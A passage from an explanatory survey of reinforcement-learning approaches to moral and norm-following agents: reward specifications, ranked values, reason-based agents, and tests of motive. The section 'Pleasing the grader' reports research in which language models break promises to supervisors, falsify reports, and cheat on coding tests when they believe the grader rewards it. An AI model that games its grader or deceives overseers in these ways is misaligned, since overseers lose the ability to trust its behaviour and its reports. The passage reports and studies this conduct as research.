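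However, under this definition, any action short of the best is wrong. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 5 for speaking when it enters, 4.9 for chiming and −5 for silence, and nothing else differs. Only speaking belongs to the best policy, so chiming and silence are both wrong. If the robot could no longer speak, chiming would become right. (This is hard to reconcile with Knoks and Slavkovik's own comparison of the two kinds of words, which lists rightness as independent of the alternatives.) A violation specification, as in the restraining bolt, avoids the problem because it defines only what breaks the norm. Speaking and chiming can then both be acceptable, and the penalty reflects how much a violation matters.

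Knoks and Slavkovik also propose reading a positive reward as good and a negative one as bad. But in a task with a fixed number of steps, adding 5 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A nurse's +1 for announcing and −5 for silence would become +6 and 0. Silent entry would count as neutral instead of bad, although the robot would behave as before. The sign of a reward may therefore reflect only the designer's arbitrary choice of zero.

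### One number for many considerations

Most actions have reasons for and against them. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy. An ordinary reward function gives each action in a given state a single number. Knoks and Slavkovik object that moral reasons come in different kinds, whereas numbers can always be added up, so a single reward loses information about the reasons behind it.

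The loss matters because a consideration can remain important after something else has outweighed it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child. You should save the child, but the promise still explains why you feel you should apologise to your friend. If saving the child is worth 100 and breaking the promise −10, a robot that stored only the total of 90 couldn't distinguish this rescue from an action worth 90 that broke no promise, so it would have no reason to apologise.

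One reply is to give each consideration its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this approach, as their verdicts on three earlier systems show:

| System | What they approve of | What they object to |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues' agent, which can ask what is ethical | It has a moral reward, so "right" and "wrong" have a clear meaning | Its behaviour is moral only incidentally, it learns only one of the morally best policies, and it has no goal besides acting morally |
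| Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man, which switches between two policies | It has a goal besides acting morally | It has no purely moral reward, so there is no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral |
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' agents with ranked values | They have several moral rewards, which leaves room for different kinds of reasons | The ranking never varies, the agent's own task counts as a moral value, and the task can outrank other values |

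The first verdict seems harsh. Knoks and Slavkovik call the agent's behaviour incidentally moral because the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. When baking a cake is right, the agent could just bake one, but it asks first because it doesn't know which situation it is in. Few people would blame it for asking, which is a failing only if rightness depends on facts the agent can't yet know.

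The verdict on Pac-Man is also stricter than it needs to be for judging compliance with a norm. We can check compliance by counting the ghosts Pac-Man eats, whatever mixture of rewards produced its behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that when someone lays down the norms in advance, it is natural to call behaviour moral to the extent that it complies with them. They don't assume that the norms are given in advance, so they need a moral reward as the standard.

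Designers can meet part of the criticism of ranked values by always ranking the task last, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan do. The fixed ranking is a harder problem, because which value matters more can depend on the situation. A child's welfare matters more than a promise when the child is drowning, but not when the child is slightly cold and you have promised to bring a friend insulin. Designers could split welfare into life, ranked above promises, and comfort, ranked below them. This handles the example, but every new counterexample may require another split, and designers would again have to anticipate every situation.

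Weights that depend on the situation, such as the activation scores in Guo and colleagues' method, are more flexible. If the child is drowning, the child's welfare might score 0.9 and the promise 0.1. If the child is only cold, welfare might score 0.2 and the promise 0.8. But the network has to learn these scores from demonstrators, who may disagree about them.

The scores also can't be negative, so a consideration can lose its weight but can't switch between counting for an action and counting against it. For example, a visitor's amusement usually counts in favour of an action, but it counts against the action if the visitor would be amused by a patient's humiliation. Designers would need another reward function to represent this.

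### The objection from justification

Separate rewards preserve information that an agent could use to explain itself, but the agent also has to be able to turn it into a reason. Scheutz and Little argue that no form of reinforcement learning achieves this:

1. People expect someone who breaks a norm to justify it, often by citing a more important norm.
2. An agent can cite a norm only if it represents that norm.
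3. A reinforcement learner never abstracts norms from its experience.
4. Therefore, it can't give the justifications people expect.

They also cite a 2017 paper by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz for the related point that methods without explicit norms have trouble with norms that depend on past events, such as the care robot's consent norm.

Suppose the hospital robot cuts through the families' waiting room to reach a patient in pain. If it has learned only Q-values, it can report that the shortcut had a value of 12 and the corridor 9, but it can't give the reason the families would want to hear, which is that someone was in pain.

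The third premise is true of an agent that has only Q-values, but not of every system that uses reinforcement learning. With some additional programming, a robot with an ordered restraining bolt could use its violation estimates for each norm to explain that it broke one norm to avoid breaking a higher-ranked one. But people had to write those norms down, so the objection is strongest against agents that learn their norms entirely from rewards. Learning norms this way is also supposed to be the main advantage of reinforcement learning.

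A robot can justify its actions without a complete moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish between asking why an action was right and asking why something counts as a reason. "A patient was in pain" answers the first question, while the second requires a moral theory, perhaps one about bad consequences or respect for human dignity. People who disagree about the theory can still accept the patient's pain as a reason.

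### An agent that learns reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed adding explicit reasons to a reinforcement learner. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, developed the proposal and tested it in a simulation where an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If someone is crossing the bridge, the agent can collide with them and knock them into the water. Another person may fall in from the shore and will drown unless the agent pulls them out.

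The agent reasons with default rules, which link a fact to a duty but allow other rules to override that duty. One rule says that if someone is on the bridge, the agent must not push them off. Another says that if someone is in the water, the agent must rescue them. The logic comes from work by John Horty. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It receives the morally relevant facts from the simulation and finds the rules that apply.
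2. It checks whether any action would satisfy all the resulting duties.
3. If no action would, it sets aside the lower-ranked rule. If it has no ranking for the two rules, it chooses between them at random.
4. If it now has a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that purpose takes control. If it only has to avoid something, the delivery network stays in control and a filter blocks the forbidden actions.

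The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or, as in these tests, a program. When the agent neglects a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact behind it. For example, if the agent waits for someone to leave the bridge while another person is drowning, the judge responds with "rescue" and "someone is in the water". The agent adds this rule if it doesn't have it yet, and ranks it above the rules it has just acted on. It then puts the rescue first whenever the same facts hold. Because the rules are ranked, nobody has to decide how many points a rescue is worth compared with a push.

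After training the networks, Dargasz gave the agent 100 episodes of feedback. It learned both rules and the judge's ranking, which put rescuing first. Dargasz compared it with an agent that maximised a weighted sum of rewards for delivering the package, rescuing people and not pushing anyone. The weight on the moral rewards came from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. (Dargasz reports training with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 that the method required to cover every starting position.) Each agent then played 1,000 test episodes:

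| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it often delivered the package before anyone fell in the water. It didn't neglect anyone who had fallen in. The reward-trained agent had learned where people fall, and it went there and waited for someone to fall in before making its delivery.

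The 44 pushes are a more serious problem. They happened in exactly the 44 episodes in which the agent detected a conflict between its duties. The reward-trained agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. The reason-based agent couldn't take this into account, because only the action its rescue network selected counted as fulfilling its duty to rescue. Any delay therefore counted as a failure, even when there was time to do both.

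Dargasz defends the ranking by assuming that the judge didn't know how long people could stay afloat, or whether a collision would push someone in. This is a good defence of the judge's advice. But an agent with plenty of experience of the bridge should be able to discover that it can satisfy both duties by waiting.

Dargasz also tested the agent when outcomes were uncertain. Every episode began with a conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed someone in during 456 of 1,000 episodes and completed the rescue in 761. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, the agent kept rushing across the bridge and pushed someone in during 450 episodes, but it completed only 413 rescues.

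Dargasz considers this constancy a form of moral robustness, because the same moral facts always lead to the same duty. Knoks and Slavkovik's criticism of fixed rankings would also apply here. In one version of Horty's logic, reasons can also determine the ranking, so it varies with the situation, but Dargasz's agent doesn't use that version.

The agent's reasons also don't fully explain its conduct. After pushing someone off the bridge in its hurry to reach a drowning person, it first rescues the person it pushed, because they are closer. Its rule only requires it to rescue people in the water. The rescue network, which was trained with a reward for getting everyone out as quickly as possible, determines how it does this. The agent can therefore give a reason for starting a rescue, but not for the order in which it rescues people.

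### Pleasing the grader

The fourth objection is that good behaviour during training is weak evidence that an agent will follow a norm when the grader scoring its behaviour is absent or mistaken. While the grader's scores are correct, an agent whose goal is to keep its promises may behave identically to one whose goal is a high score, in which case training gives the promise-keeping agent no advantage.

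Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested language models for this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and give more detail in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and observing whether the behaviour changes too.

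A model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test, so Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents written as if the claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on this information, so the models had no example to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader over the leadership. Changing only one belief would leave the result ambiguous, because a model that learns what the grader rewards may infer that users like it too.

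They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
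|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. These runs alone would have made it seem fairly reliable at keeping promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law more often as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This suggests that the model became more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to authority in general.

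They tested the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. They also trained three models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

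The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways Højmark and colleagues did not intend.

One reply to the objection is that an agent can't try to please its grader unless it represents the grader. Højmark and colleagues don't count a model as reward-seeking merely because it earns high rewards. A simple Q-learner playing Pac-Man has no concept of a grader, so it can't seek a grader's approval. But this reply doesn't help a hospital much, because the hospital would probably want a robot capable enough to understand who is evaluating it.

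Another reply is that caring about approval is a normal part of following norms, since a norm exists only where people demand something of each other. If patients and staff no longer wanted robots to announce themselves, a good robot should stop doing so. But the robot should respond to the demands of the whole community, which its grader may not represent. If a nurse trains the robot, she is only one member of that community, and a robot that learns to satisfy only her may behave well when she is watching and ignore everyone else.

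More training may not solve the problem. If the grader penalises a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, the model may learn only that this grader checks for broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the penalty could change the model's beliefs about what earns a reward without changing its underlying preferences.

### Raising the cost of helping

Mao and colleagues study motives by raising the cost of good behaviour. They say that one agent behaves more morally than another if rising costs change its morally relevant behaviour less, provided it still responds to costs when nothing moral is at stake. Without the second condition, an agent that never adapted to anything would pass.

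In a simulation by Mao and colleagues, a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent can't reach the trees, often fails to pick fruit from shrubs, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can help by picking a yellow fruit and dropping it for the short one. A desert separates the red fruit from the yellow fruit, and the wider it is, the more eating time the tall agent loses by crossing it to help.

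The tall agent's reward falls when it gets too far ahead of the short agent:

reward = reward from fruit − β × max(tall agent's recent reward − short agent's recent reward, 0)

β determines how much the inequality matters. If the tall agent's recent reward is 10 and the short agent's is 4, the penalty is 4.5 with a β of 0.75, but only 1.5 with a β of 0.25. The tall agents trained with deserts up to 15 squares wide, and the tests went up to 20. As the desert widened, the agent with a β of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5. The agent with 0.25 stopped helping altogether once there was a cost.

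Mao and colleagues don't conclude that any of these agents was more moral than the others, because they didn't test the second condition. They also doubt that the agents would change their behaviour if the short agent disappeared, leaving nobody to help.

The result for the first condition is not very surprising, since β determines how much fruit the tall agent will give up to reduce the inequality. The experiment measures how strong the agent's motive is but doesn't identify the motive, because an agent that expected a large reward from its grader for helping might also cross a wide desert. Researchers could learn more by combining the two methods, making the agent give up more to help while also changing what it believes its grader rewards.

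Keeping a norm also isn't always right. A hospital robot might reasonably skip announcing itself when a life is at risk, but it shouldn't give a patient the wrong medication to save an hour. A more informative test would gradually increase what the agent must give up to keep each of several norms, and find the point at which it abandons each one. Researchers could then compare these points with how strongly the community demands each norm.
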